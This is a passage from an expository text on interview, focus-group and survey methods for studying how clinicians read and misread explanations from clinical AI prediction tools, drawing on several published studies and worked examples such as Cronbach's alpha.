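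Interviews also show what clinicians want explanations for. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 studies of hospital staff, published between 2020 and 2024, most of which used interviews. In nine studies, clinicians wanted an explanation mainly to check the output. Dietitians using a malnutrition score, for instance, looked at the contributing factors when they doubted the score. In eight studies, clinicians wanted explanations to help them decide what to do next.

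Far fewer wanted to know how the model works. In two studies, participants were interested in the output but not in the model, and one resident physician wanted only to know which factors and values to look at, and why. In two others, some participants also wanted to understand the model as a whole, and in one of those, people who knew more about predictive modelling were more interested. Developers should therefore be wary of explaining machine learning to everyone. However, Mingels and colleagues noticed that many of their clinicians seemed to lack a deep understanding of AI, which may have limited the needs they could express, and they interviewed AI experts partly to fill that gap.

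Two of the recurring wishes are risky to grant as they stand. The first is for explanations that agree with what clinicians already know. In several studies, participants accepted explanations more readily when the factors matched their clinical knowledge. Checking for this match is a reasonable way to catch nonsense, but it would let through a bad prediction with familiar-looking factors and might reject a good one based on something new.

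The second request is for factors that clinicians can change. One participant objected to seeing a history of hypertension on the list because nobody can change it. Van Dort and colleagues found that clinicians commonly used the listed factors to work out what to change for the patient's benefit, although most of the models were not designed for this. This is the same mistake as treating the +12 beside lactate as a target for treatment, but here clinicians are asking for it as a feature. An interviewer who simply passes the request on to the developers would help build the mistake into the product.

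The problems that would stop clinicians from using a tool often have little to do with its explanations. Participants in the reviewed studies complained of false alarms, screens that took too much thought in the middle of the night, and a score calculated at set times of day, before key data had arrived for some patients. A researcher who watches a doctor work through a prepared case at a quiet time might never learn about these problems.

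### Three explanations of one heart failure prediction

Haas and colleagues used their guide to compare three kinds of explanation. They interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and one internist in Germany, for 27 to 43 minutes each. The prototype was an early-warning system for decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. It predicted the risk from seven blood measurements, including lactate, haemoglobin and NT-proBNP, a substance the heart releases under strain. The model was trained on data from only 118 patients, which was enough to produce realistic explanations but not to guide treatment.

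Each clinician saw the same patient and the same prediction, explained in three ways. One was a SHAP bar chart. Another was a table of counterfactual explanations, with three sets of altered blood values and the risk the model would predict for each. The third was an Anchors rule, an if-then statement of the conditions under which the model reaches a particular prediction. This rule used two blood values and put the risk between 67% and 100%. The researchers varied the order of the explanations between interviews and at the end asked each clinician to rank them.

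| Explanation | Mean rank (1 is best) | Main attraction | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP bar chart | 1.26 | A quick overview of many factors | Unclear labels and units; no normal ranges |
| Counterfactual table | 2.20 | Shows how changes in values affect the predicted risk | Too many numbers to read in a busy clinic |
| Anchors rule | 2.53 | Readable in seconds | Told cardiologists what they already knew |

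Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first and ten ranked Anchors last, though two liked Anchors best. The interviews suggested reasons to keep the other two explanations, which a developer might have dropped based on the ranking alone. Eight participants wanted to combine explanations, and one suggested showing the SHAP chart by default with the counterfactual table a click away. Others thought the Anchors rule would suit a discharge letter or a doctor outside cardiology.

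The interviews also revealed two misreadings of the counterfactual table. Six participants at first thought its three rows were the patient's readings over time, but each row was a separate what-if scenario for the same patient. In the more dangerous misreading, one cardiologist said the table showed which treatments to pursue, because it showed which changes would lower the risk. Another warned that a colleague might wrongly give a blood transfusion to raise the haemoglobin. A third participant pointed out that doctors cannot influence NT-proBNP directly.

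Haas and colleagues had a label for remarks that an explanation could help doctors choose a treatment, and counted these as positive. Six people made nine such remarks about the counterfactual table, so what may have been a misunderstanding was counted as praise. The tally alone does not show this problem, but the researchers treat it as a safety issue in their discussion and recommend limiting the table to changes that make clinical sense.

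### A chart that became intuitive

The SHAP chart easily won the comparison, but the participants had help reading it. Before showing each explanation, the interviewers briefly told them how to read it. Several were still unsure about the axis labels and units, and one cardiologist with 25 years' experience said, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is." The interviewers explained again, and most participants then described the chart as intuitive.

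The researchers labelled comments from seven of the 15 participants as confusion about the SHAP chart, yet 14 said it helped them understand the prediction. Both findings could hold if the confusion came first and the interviewer cleared it up. In that case, the positive responses are about a chart that someone had explained, and a cardiologist opening it alone between appointments would not have that help.

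Haas and colleagues acknowledge that they studied clinicians' perceptions of the chart after some guidance, not whether clinicians can read it unaided. They have a fair defence, because cardiologists would complete a tutorial, receive a printed guide and assess their own understanding before using the finished system, so an explained chart may be the right thing to study. The interviewer's explanation then becomes part of the product, and the developers would have to show that their tutorial works equally well.

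Only a few clinicians asked in detail what SHAP values mean. The inference that clinicians therefore need little technical instruction is harder to defend, because people who misread a chart without noticing have no reason to ask. The interviewers also didn't test participants after explaining the chart, so "intuitive" describes only how well participants thought they understood it.

This may also explain why the German result looks so different from earlier ones. In four of the studies in the 2026 review, clinicians had trouble with SHAP plots or values. Some complained of too many dots, and one said, "I am not a mathematician." The German participants had a simpler chart, with bars for seven blood values, and they also had help, so we can't tell how much the chart and the help each contributed.

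For *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* (2025), Singh, Brima and colleagues interviewed two neurologists and four radiologists in four sessions, alone or in pairs, about explanations for a model that detects dementia in brain scans. Before showing the experts a case and the explanations, they described the aims of explainable AI, such as trustworthiness, confidence and informativeness, and how researchers classify its methods. The German interviewers had told people how to read a display, but this introduction also told them what a good explanation is supposed to achieve. If an expert then praises an explanation for inspiring confidence, they may be repeating an aim the researchers had just listed.

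The experts still criticised the explanations after the introduction. The radiologists found heatmaps of little use because they have to describe findings region by region, and they preferred short written summaries. The neurologists worried that showing how similar patients had declined could make their own patients needlessly anxious. These objections come from the experts' work and not from the introduction, so they are probably the most reliable part of the results. Singh and colleagues also concede that they did not choose the neurologists at random and that the neurologists may already have favoured explainable AI.

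The remedy is to leave misunderstandings uncorrected for a while. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), interviewers showed participants, who were not clinicians, three explanations of an AI system's score for one applicant, one at a time. After each answer, participants said how they had reached it. They also had to predict a second applicant's score from the first applicant's explanations, which revealed whether they realised that those explanations applied only to the first applicant.

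An interviewer could do the same with the sepsis display. The doctor would first see it without any help and say what the +12 means, what would happen to the patient if a drug lowered her lactate, and whether lactate would add 12 points for the next patient too. The interviewer would note the answers, explain the display, and only then ask for an opinion. Researchers could then report how many doctors misread the display before it was explained and how many liked it once they understood it. Waiting to correct mistakes is a little uncomfortable for the interviewer, but it takes only a few minutes.

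### Two explanations for one alert

Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units, for 45 to 60 minutes each, to find out whether clinicians mind when two explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. Their prototype warned up to eight hours ahead that a patient would trigger the hospital's early warning score, which combines vital signs such as breathing rate and blood pressure.

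For each of two patients, the screen showed the three main factors according to each of two methods. For the first patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that triggered the alarm, but the other method didn't list it. For the second patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The prediction was correct for both patients.

The disagreement did not trouble the participants much. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and one nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". One reason was that 12 of the 14 saw the explanation as a prompt to review the patient, to be weighed with everything else they knew. If a nurse is going to the bedside anyway, it matters little that the screen names the wrong vital sign. Three participants added that different explanations can lead to the same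 decision. A survey item about disagreement might have recorded the lack of concern but not the reasons for it.

Both alerts were correct, which limits the finding. At the bedside, clinicians don't know in advance whether an alert is correct, and an explanation that makes no sense could be one of the few signs that it is false. The study could not show whether clinicians would use an explanation that way. Three participants also warned that ambiguous factors can cause confusion, and a senior doctor said that information out of context could be enough to make a clinician less certain. Rahman and colleagues suggest that future studies include predictions that conflict with clinicians' own reasoning.

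### Pleasing the interviewer and predicting oneself

People tend to criticise a system less when its makers are present. One of the two German interviewers had helped to develop the prototype, though neither had a direct relationship with the participants. Rahman and colleagues first recruited current and former clinical collaborators. Many studies don't give readers enough information to judge this risk. Van Dort and colleagues found that hardly any of the 16 studies they reviewed adequately described the relationship between researchers and participants.

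Politeness can't easily explain why SHAP did better than Anchors, since the same team had prepared both and participants were blunt about Anchors. Asking people to compare several versions is a good way to reduce the effect of politeness, because they can criticise one version without rejecting the whole project. Politeness could more easily have inflated the finding that all 15 participants thought explanations made the tool more valuable, since none of them saw the tool without an explanation and few participants would tell researchers that the whole idea was unnecessary.

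The simplest protection is an interviewer who had no part in building the system and says so. If that isn't possible, researchers can at least disclose any connection to the system. In their second paper, Mingels and colleagues report that over half of the team works in a department that is generally optimistic about AI, and that this may have shaped the research. Disclosure lets readers discount the results a little, though it doesn't remove the bias.

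Some researchers also send their findings back to the participants, which they call member checking. Eight of the 14 Australians replied, and the team revised its themes in response. This can correct a researcher's misinterpretation, but not answers that were inaccurate because participants were too polite or were wrong about themselves.

Clinicians are particularly at risk of misjudging themselves when interviewers ask how they would use a tool they have never had. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most at first and less as clinicians gain experience with a tool. That is plausible, but they interviewed each participant only once, and no participant reported using AI-driven decision support at work. Their conclusion is a prediction that only a study following clinicians over months could confirm.

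Clinicians can be poor at predicting their own behaviour. Eccles, Hrisos and colleagues (2006) reviewed ten studies in *Do self-reported intentions predict clinicians' behaviour*. One study asked 120 nurses how firmly they intended to follow hand hygiene rules. Their intentions correlated at 0.39 with what they later reported doing, but at only 0.09 with what observers saw, where 0 means no relationship. Across all ten studies, intentions predicted clinicians' behaviour about as well as they predict other people's, but most of the better results relied on clinicians' own reports of what they did.

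The same gap may exist in the hospital studies. In three studies of tools not yet in use, clinicians thought explanations could help them communicate risks to patients. The dietitians who already had the malnutrition score reported that they did not mention it to patients and that their conversations had not changed. The comparison is only suggestive because the tools and professions differed. Where a tool is in use, researchers can interview its users about what they did with their last patient instead of what they expect to do with the next one.

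### Counting people and counting remarks

Interview studies often report numbers, which readers easily turn into percentages. For each finding, Haas and colleagues give both the number of remarks and the number of people who made them. On usefulness, the counterfactual table received 12 positive remarks from ten people and nine negative remarks from five. The remarks were almost evenly split, but twice as many people made positive remarks as negative ones. A tally of remarks gives more weight to talkative participants and to topics that an interviewer probes for longer.

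Even careful researchers can confuse the number of remarks with the number of people who made them. Haas and colleagues write that 11 respondents had negative perceptions of how complete the Anchors rule was, but their table records 11 remarks from ten people.

Counting people is better than counting mentions, so Rahman and colleagues counted each participant only once per topic. The result still isn't a percentage of clinicians. Seven of the 14 Australian participants asked for explanations that were simple, concise and optional. The other seven may have disagreed, or the subject may never have come up, because participants in a semi-structured interview don't all get the same follow-up questions. Reporting this as "50% of clinicians want simple explanations" would treat silence as disagreement and 14 people as a representative sample of the profession.

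Nevedal and colleagues argue that adding numbers to qualitative results doesn't make them more rigorous and can mislead. One compromise is to use words that stand for fixed ranges. *Research recruitment and consent methods in a pandemic*, an interview study of COVID-19 patients, used "a few" for one to four participants, "some" for five to eight, "many" for nine to 12 and "most" for 13 to 16. Readers can still tell common views from rare ones, without being tempted to apply a percentage to every hospital. For the most important misreadings, a single case can be enough to act on. If one cardiologist out of 15 mistakes a table of hypothetical blood values for treatment advice, the developers should fix the table without waiting to learn how many others would do the same.

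## Focus groups: the case for letting clinicians discuss explanations together

In the German interviews about heart failure, one cardiologist took the table of hypothetical blood values for treatment advice, and another warned that a colleague might make a similar mistake. Each was alone with the interviewers. In a focus group they might have argued about the misreading, and the researchers would have learned whether colleagues correct such a mistake or adopt it.

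Advocates of focus groups care more about the exchanges between participants than about their separate opinions. Baillie points out in *Exchanging focus groups for individual interviews when collecting qualitative data* that focus group participants create the data by talking to each other, whereas in an interview the researcher sets the agenda by asking questions. Oregon State University's *Chapter 12. Focus Groups* warns against treating a group as a way to interview more people at once.

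Focus groups suit hospitals because an AI explanation there often has more than one reader. A nurse who sees the sepsis score may call a doctor and mention the +12 beside lactate as a reason for calling. A group discussion can show whether nurses and doctors interpret the figure the same way, and whether a doctor would take a call seriously because of it. Even so, only five of the 16 hospital studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed used focus groups.

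### How a focus group runs

A focus group usually has six to eight people, according to *How to use and assess qualitative research methods*, and an experienced moderator leads it from a topic guide. A second researcher can note what the recording misses, such as who nodded and who glanced at the consultant before answering. If a nurse says that the minus sign beside a normal temperature makes no sense, an interviewer would ask her why, but a moderator asks whether anyone in the group reads it differently and then lets them discuss it.

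The hardest decision is whom to put in the same group. People in the same job can skip the basics and may speak more freely, but disagreements between roles only emerge if both are present. *The Significance of a Cerebrovascular Accident Outcome Prediction Model* (2025) describes separate discussions for patients with their carers and for health professionals about a model that predicts recovery from stroke, and the mock-up display could be revised between stages. A study can also hold separate sessions first and then a mixed one on the points where the professions differed.

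Researchers label the transcripts much as they would label interviews, but they also need to record whether anyone challenged each remark, whether the others took it up, and whether somebody changed their mind. The group is the unit of analysis, because what the fifth speaker says depends partly on the first four. Twenty-one people in three sessions produce three discussions, not 21 independent opinions. Researchers can fairly report that two of the three groups argued about the minus sign, but they shouldn't report that 14 of 21 clinicians found it confusing unless each of them answered privately before the discussion.

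### Five versions of one chart

Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020), in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, used focus groups to design a display for a model that predicted whether a child in a paediatric intensive care unit would die in hospital. SHAP attributions explained each prediction. The researchers mocked up five versions of the display. Some showed every input separately, and others combined related inputs, such as all the blood pressure readings. Four gave the risk as a percentage and one gave it as odds. Most used ranked bars, and one used a force plot, which lines up all the inputs' contributions along a single strip.

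Twenty-one doctors and nurses from one children's hospital took part in three sessions of about 90 minutes, with five to eight people in each. They discussed the model, criticised the five versions, and then filled in a questionnaire about the design they preferred.

Everyone wanted percentages and combined inputs. Other preferences varied by job. Doctors hoped to use the explanations to decide which patients to see first. Nurses wanted alerts to changes, and information that would help them intervene or justify asking a doctor to come. Nurses tended to prefer simple, fixed charts, while doctors preferred ones they could explore. Participants who knew more about modelling also asked how the researchers had built the model and how it compared with existing mortality scores.

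Barda and colleagues report this as a difference in clinicians' goals and information needs. They did not test how much anyone understood, but Gambetti and colleagues summarise the finding as a difference in clinicians' capacity to digest the information. A nurse who asks for a simpler chart may understand the complicated one but have no time to read it.

The groups were good at finding missing context. Participants said a high predicted risk based on a low consciousness score would worry them less if they knew the child was sedated and paralysed. They also wanted the baseline displayed more prominently, since a risk of 40% is more alarming when the usual risk is 2%. Similarly, the 34% in the invented sepsis display means little without the 10% baseline beside it.

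Barda and colleagues scheduled the sessions around people's availability, and the nurses ended up together in one session. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed discussion between different roles. A doctor in the room could have told the nurses whether a SHAP chart would justify a call. The scheduling also weakens the comparison between professions. The nurses' shared preference for simple charts may be typical of nurses, or it may have come from that one conversation. They answered the questionnaire afterwards, so the conversation may have influenced those answers too.

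### Clinicians and developers in one meeting

*Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023) concerns a system for a neurological intensive care unit in Zurich that predicts whether patients who have had a particular kind of brain haemorrhage will later lose blood supply to part of the brain. The study is well known for contrasting developers, who wanted people to be able to interpret the model, with clinicians, who wanted to know whether its results were clinically plausible.

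Of the 112 clinicians and developers in the study, 95 answered a survey and 11 were interviewed. Only six, three clinicians and three developers, attended the single 90-minute online focus group. The moderators asked what explainability meant for this system and how time and risk changed the need for it.

Bienefeld and colleagues report that a senior doctor in the focus group said that when the score rises, clinicians must be able to see within minutes whether it makes sense and whether to order an emergency scan. The team then designed a screen with a quick overview and further detail for anyone with time to explore it.

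The article reports the contrast between interpretability and plausibility under the interviews, seven of which were think-aloud sessions with the prototype. The researchers used the same analysis for the focus group and interview transcripts, so the group may have contributed to the contrast, but the article quotes no exchange in which a developer and a clinician disagree.

The interviews raised questions that doctors and developers could usefully have discussed together. One doctor wanted to know whether the risk would go down after a dose of mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure in the skull. The model had learned only correlations, and Bienefeld and colleagues warn that clinicians who experiment with its inputs could mistake a lower score for a lower real risk. Another doctor distrusted a prediction because it drew on a high white blood cell count, which the doctor did not know to be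 linked to the condition. Developers saw unknown patterns as the main benefit of machine learning. With both groups present, a moderator could have asked what evidence would persuade a clinician to accept an unfamiliar factor. The answer would be more useful to a developer than knowing that the two groups differ.

### Four doctors, then four nurses

In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) tested a mock-up of a system that recommends ventilator settings, first with four resident doctors and then with four intensive care nurses. They kept the professions apart so that the doctors would not sway the nurses. They call the sessions group usability walkthroughs, but each had a moderator, prepared questions and a note-taker, much like a small focus group.

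For each explanation, participants first looked at the screen in silence. They then discussed it, agreed on answers to a few factual questions, chose between alternative versions, and rated the chosen version privately.

Both groups answered all the factual questions correctly, such as which input had an importance of 80% and which sections of the input list had missing values. But when the nurses privately rated how easy the input list was to understand, their ratings were mostly neutral or negative, even though they were rating the simplest version. Perhaps one nurse supplied the answers and the others went along. Or perhaps they all understood the list but disliked the clutter, since several complained of too much information. We can't tell which from a joint answer. The questions also tested whether people could find things on the screen, so someone could easily answer them correctly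 and still make a mistake like the one about lactate.

The doctors liked more detail than the nurses did, as Barda and colleagues also found in Pittsburgh. This makes it less likely that the Pittsburgh nurses' preferences came from one conversation. The evidence is still thin, and familiarity could explain part of the gap, because the doctors had taken part in earlier stages of the ventilation project and the nurses had not.

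All four doctors rejected a third explanation, which summarised the model as an if-then rule or a decision tree. They feared that it made the system look simpler than it was and that inexperienced colleagues would learn rules nobody had validated. These were sensible concerns, and the discussion let the developers hear the reasons for the rejection. But the researchers then decided not to show the explanation to the nurses. Although separate sessions kept the doctors from talking over the nurses, the doctors still determined what the nurses could comment on.

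A shortlist of explanations from group discussion is best treated as provisional. In *An Explainable AI Application (AF’fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients*, She, Siriaraya and colleagues (2025) held group design sessions where cardiologists assessed seven kinds of explanation for a model that predicts whether an irregular heartbeat will return after treatment. The team kept four, including comparison with other patients. Different cardiologists later tried a working version, each in a separate session with two interviewers, and heavily criticised comparing heart tracings between patients, because risk factors vary so much from person to person. The group format may not explain this change of view, which could also be due to the new participants and the working system.

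### Groups against interviews

In *Comparing focus groups and individual interviews*, Guest, Namey and colleagues (2017) used a randomised experiment to test whether people say more in a group. They assigned 350 African American men in Durham, North Carolina, to 40 focus groups or 40 individual interviews about health. The same woman ran every session and asked the same 13 questions.

The researchers measured how many different answers the men gave when asked to name the most common health problems in their community, and how often the men volunteered sensitive information about themselves. The first three rows of the table use figures from FHI 360's *Learning about focus groups from an RCT*, an account by a colleague of the researchers, and the last row is derived from those figures.

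| | 40 interviews (40 men) | 40 focus groups (310 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Different health problems named | 31 | 32 |
| Different problems per man | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Times mental illness came up as a personal disclosure | 6 | 15 |
| The same, per 100 men | 15 | about 5 |

Per session, the two methods produced equally long lists, but the focus groups needed nearly eight times as many people, which matters when the participants are intensive care doctors.

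The result on sensitive information surprised the researcher who reported it. All ten sensitive topics came up more often in the groups, four significantly so, and two came up only there. One man's openness may encourage another's, but a group also contains more men who might disclose something. Per man, mental illness came up about three times as often in the interviews, though the published totals may not count every man who spoke about it in a group. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a group session brings out more sensitive material than an interview session, but it doesn't show that an individual is more candid in a group. Guest and colleagues also note that the interviewer was white, which may have affected private conversations differently from group discussions.

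Smaller comparisons in medicine also found that groups produce less per person than interviews. In *Revealing barriers and facilitators to use a new genetic test*, five groups with 33 participants raised 30 different points, about as many as 15 interviews (29) and more than 32 questionnaires (21). *Participatory methods used in the evaluation of medical devices* found that, with equal numbers of participants, interviews produced more themes but groups took less of the researchers' time.

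None of these comparisons involved AI explanations, and all of them mainly counted topics. Naming health problems is also an unfavourable test for focus groups, because people can do it without help from colleagues. It is plausible that discussion reveals how clinicians settle a disagreement about a chart, but this is largely untested.

### How one reading spreads

In a hypothetical focus group, six clinicians look at the sepsis display. Before any discussion, each writes down how a drug that only lowered the patient's lactate would change her real risk. Three correctly write that they can't tell from the display, and the other three write that her risk would fall by 12 points.

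A consultant opens the discussion by proposing clearing the lactate to bring the risk down to 22%. Two colleagues agree and start discussing how to do it. A junior doctor who had written the correct answer says nothing. When the moderator asks the question again at the end, five of the six give the wrong answer.

Suppose a second group starts with the same mix of answers, but a nurse speaks first. She remembers a patient who was otherwise improving when his lactate rose on adrenaline, which can raise lactate by itself. The consultant sees the point and says the number must be a marker of how sick people are. All six finish with the correct answer.

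The two groups began with equal understanding, and the difference between them came from who spoke first. From the transcripts alone, though, it would look as if the first group had misunderstood the display and the second had understood it. This is the most serious objection to using focus groups to measure understanding. The researcher can't score individuals from the discussion, and a group's joint answer may belong to one person. The genetic test comparison had a related problem, because the researchers had focus group data only at group level and so could not compare remarks per person statistically.

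Written answers before and after the discussion solve much of this problem by showing what each person thought at first and whether the discussion changed it. Jung and colleagues collected private ratings only after the discussion, so we can't tell whether all four doctors rejected the rule independently or one persuaded the others.

Researchers should not count silence in a focus group as agreement. A junior doctor who says nothing might agree, might be afraid to contradict the consultant, or might not be paying attention. A moderator can invite the most junior people to speak first, or ask for a show of hands with eyes closed, but some people will still hold back.

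Senior clinicians who dominate a focus group distort its results, but they also dominate on the ward. If the junior doctor stays silent after the consultant's mistake in a focus group, the same could happen on a ward round, and the patient might receive a pointless drug. In that sense, the distorted discussion is a finding about how clinicians work together. This defence is strongest when the participants normally work together. It is weaker for strangers, whose deference may be only politeness.

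### When a group is the better choice

A focus group suits questions about a display that several people will share. For example, a hospital may be deciding whether nurses and doctors should see the same sepsis explanation, and whether a nurse may cite it when calling for help. The hospital needs to hear the two professions negotiate. Interviews would give it each profession's opinions but wouldn't show how the two groups would reconcile them.

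Groups also work well early in design, when developers have several rough versions and little of the clinicians' time. Participants can object to each other's suggestions, which keeps developers from building a feature that much of the unit would refuse to use. A think-aloud study or individual questions are better for finding out how many doctors make the mistake about lactate, because in a group one colleague's remark could correct everyone before the researcher had counted the mistakes.

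## Surveys: the case for asking everyone the same questions

To count how many doctors misread the +12 beside lactate, a researcher has to ask each of them the same question before they talk to one another. A survey is the easiest way to do that. If all 14 of the Australian intensive care clinicians had been asked on a questionnaire whether they wanted simple explanations, the share who said yes would at least have been a true percentage of the group.

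Identical questions also make fair comparisons possible. Researchers can show 100 doctors the sepsis display as a bar chart and another 100 the same prediction with a written explanation, ask both groups the same questions, and use a statistical test to judge whether chance could explain the difference in their answers. A survey takes a few minutes and needs no interviewer, so it can reach night staff, small hospitals and specialties that rarely volunteer for a 45-minute call. If it is anonymous, clinicians have less reason to be polite to the developers.

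### What physicians wanted from computers in 1980

Doctors wanted explanations from computer programs before modern AI existed. Around 1980, several research groups were building rule-based programs to advise doctors. One of the best known was MYCIN, Edward Shortliffe's program for choosing antibiotics. For *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed 146 physicians to find out what would make such programs acceptable. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 worked at Stanford's medical school or practised nearby. The physicians rated 15 statements about what a consultation program should be able to do, on a scale scored from −2 to +2.

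| The program should... | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| be portable, so that physicians can use it anywhere | 1.14 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

In one survey, physicians cared more about a program that could explain itself than about one that was never wrong. Interviews would probably have shown that explanations mattered to them, but not how explanations ranked against the 14 other demands in the survey.

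Asking everyone the same questions also let Teach and Shortliffe compare groups. Surgeons accepted an average of 4.35 out of eight proposed uses of computers, while doctors in medical specialties accepted 6.03, a large gap of about one standard deviation. Participants in the course received the same questionnaire again at the end, and half completed it. Their demands had risen from an average of 0.44 to 0.72, but they did not accept significantly more uses than before.

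The 1.42 is the physicians' rating of explanations in principle, not of any particular explanation, so it doesn't show whether they would have understood one. The questionnaire may also have influenced some answers. Three-quarters of the physicians agreed that medical computing should count as basic medical research, like biochemistry, but the researchers suspected that fewer would have agreed if the question hadn't been asked alongside dozens of others about computers.

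### Who sends the form back

Teach and Shortliffe mailed the questionnaire to 149 physicians outside the course and got 61 back (41%), even after a reminder. Suppose 49 of the 61 (80%) had favoured some proposal. Support among all 149 would be 33% if the 88 missing physicians all opposed it and 92% if they all favoured it. Neither extreme is likely, but a bigger mailing with the same response rate would leave the range just as wide.

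Researchers can sometimes guess the direction of the error. Physicians who had signed up for the course had more positive expectations of computers than those who answered the mailing without signing up. Those who did not reply may have been even less enthusiastic. Teach and Shortliffe still saw no reason to expect a markedly different result from a national survey, although they acknowledged in a footnote that they could not generalise with certainty.

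The best remedies for a low response rate are a short form, several reminders, and a one-question version for people who didn't answer the full survey. The problem is worse for researchers who post a link in a professional group, because they don't know how many clinicians saw it and so can't calculate a response rate.

### Several items for one idea

A single survey item such as "I understand this explanation" is an unreliable measure, because a tired doctor may tick the wrong box or take a word in an unusual sense. Researchers therefore combine several items about the same idea into a scale, adding up or averaging the answers so that these errors partly cancel out. A scale is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what its designers say it measures.

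One way to check reliability is to give people the same scale twice. Teach and Shortliffe did this with ten people and found a correlation of 0.94. Another is to check whether people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others. The usual statistic for this is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

Here k is the number of items, and variance measures how spread out the answers are. Suppose five clinicians rate the sepsis display from 1 to 5 on three items.

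| Clinician | "It is clear" | "It has enough detail" | "I understand it" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Variance | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.80 | 8 |

The item variances add up to 2.88. If the answers to the three items were unrelated, the variance of the totals would also be about 2.88, and alpha would be about 0. But clinicians who gave one item a high rating gave the others high ratings too, so the variance of the totals is 8, and alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 2.88/8) = 0.96.

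Many researchers want an alpha of at least 0.7. *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a 2026 survey in Romania, calls an alpha of 0.703 acceptable and one of 0.693 borderline, although a difference that small means very little.

A high alpha is easy to over-interpret. If some people tick 5 for every item and the rest tick 3 for every item, alpha is exactly 1, whatever the items are about. The five clinicians in the table could also all have misread the +12 and still given consistent answers.

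### Checking what the items measure

A common first check of validity is to ask experts whether each item belongs in the scale. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, did this for an Italian translation of a ten-item scale. Fifteen experts marked each item as necessary, useful but not necessary, or not necessary. The researchers then calculated a content validity ratio:

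CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

N is the number of experts and n is the number who chose "necessary". The ratio is 1 if everyone chooses it and 0 if exactly half do. The researchers required at least 0.49, and only the item "I think that most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly" fell short, with 0.08. They dropped it, which was sensible because a doctor can only guess how quickly other people would learn.

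Factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of items people answer in similar ways, can show whether a questionnaire measures one idea or several. In the Romanian survey, the 28 items fell into four groups. One group combined explainability with clinical validation and how prepared professionals felt, so a high score on it would not show what respondents thought of explanations specifically.

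Researchers also pretest a questionnaire by asking people how they read each item. Attanasio and Mortezapour had five students think aloud while filling in the Italian form, and made small changes as a result. This can reveal as much as a think-aloud study of the AI display. One doctor might take "I understand this explanation" to mean that she can read the labels, another that she knows why the model chose 34%, and a third that he knows what to do next. If all three tick 4, the same score has three different meanings. A researcher who heard this in a pretest would split the item. The pretest should involve the people who will get the real form, because five students can't show how busy physicians would read it.

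### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, proposed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, in which people rate eight statements from 1 to 5. One statement in this draft version is "I understand this explanation of how the tool works", with the system's name in place of "tool". Others cover whether the explanation is detailed enough, seems complete, and helps users judge when to trust the system. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how far users "feel that they understand" the AI, so the scale measures perceived understanding. They recommend separate methods to find out how users think the system works, and keep that distinction in the published version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023).

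To check the items, they asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers, many of them computer scientists, to rate nine draft items as essential, useful or unnecessary. They dropped the item that confused people most, a statement that the explanation contained irrelevant details. It was the only item where agreement counted against the explanation, so on the final scale people who tend to agree with everything always raise the score.

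The evidence that the scale works is weaker than its popularity suggests. Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86, but the only ratings they had described by that point were experts' opinions of the items, not users' opinions of an explanation. A later study, *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data*, used the scale with people rating explanations and found an alpha of 0.91, which supports its reliability.

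To test validity, the team had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as how cruise control works. The bad ones were sparse and included irrelevant details and mistakes. Good explanations scored 42.75 on average and bad ones 30.00. The effect size was very large (a Cohen's d of 1.5, which is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation), but with so few people the result was not statistically significant at the usual level. The average of 42.75 is also higher than eight items rated from 1 to 5 allow, since they can total at most 40. The volunteers may have rated all nine draft items.

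Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid. It seems safer to conclude only that it can probably distinguish a decent explanation from a visibly bad one. Clinical displays pose a harder problem, since SHAP charts look professional and people can misread them without noticing.

The wording has also changed between studies. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), participants rated whether, based on the explanations, they understood how the trained model works. Agreeing with that is a much bigger claim than saying you understand the explanation. A doctor could reasonably give the sepsis display a 5 on the first version and a 2 on the second, so scores from studies with different wording are hard to compare.

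### The System Causability Scale

*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) adapts the System Usability Scale, a popular ten-item questionnaire from 1986, to judge explanations in medicine and elsewhere. The resulting System Causability Scale also has ten items, each rated from 1 to 5, and the score is the total divided by 50. As an illustration, one doctor's ratings of a well-known heart disease risk calculator added up to 43, giving a score of 0.86.

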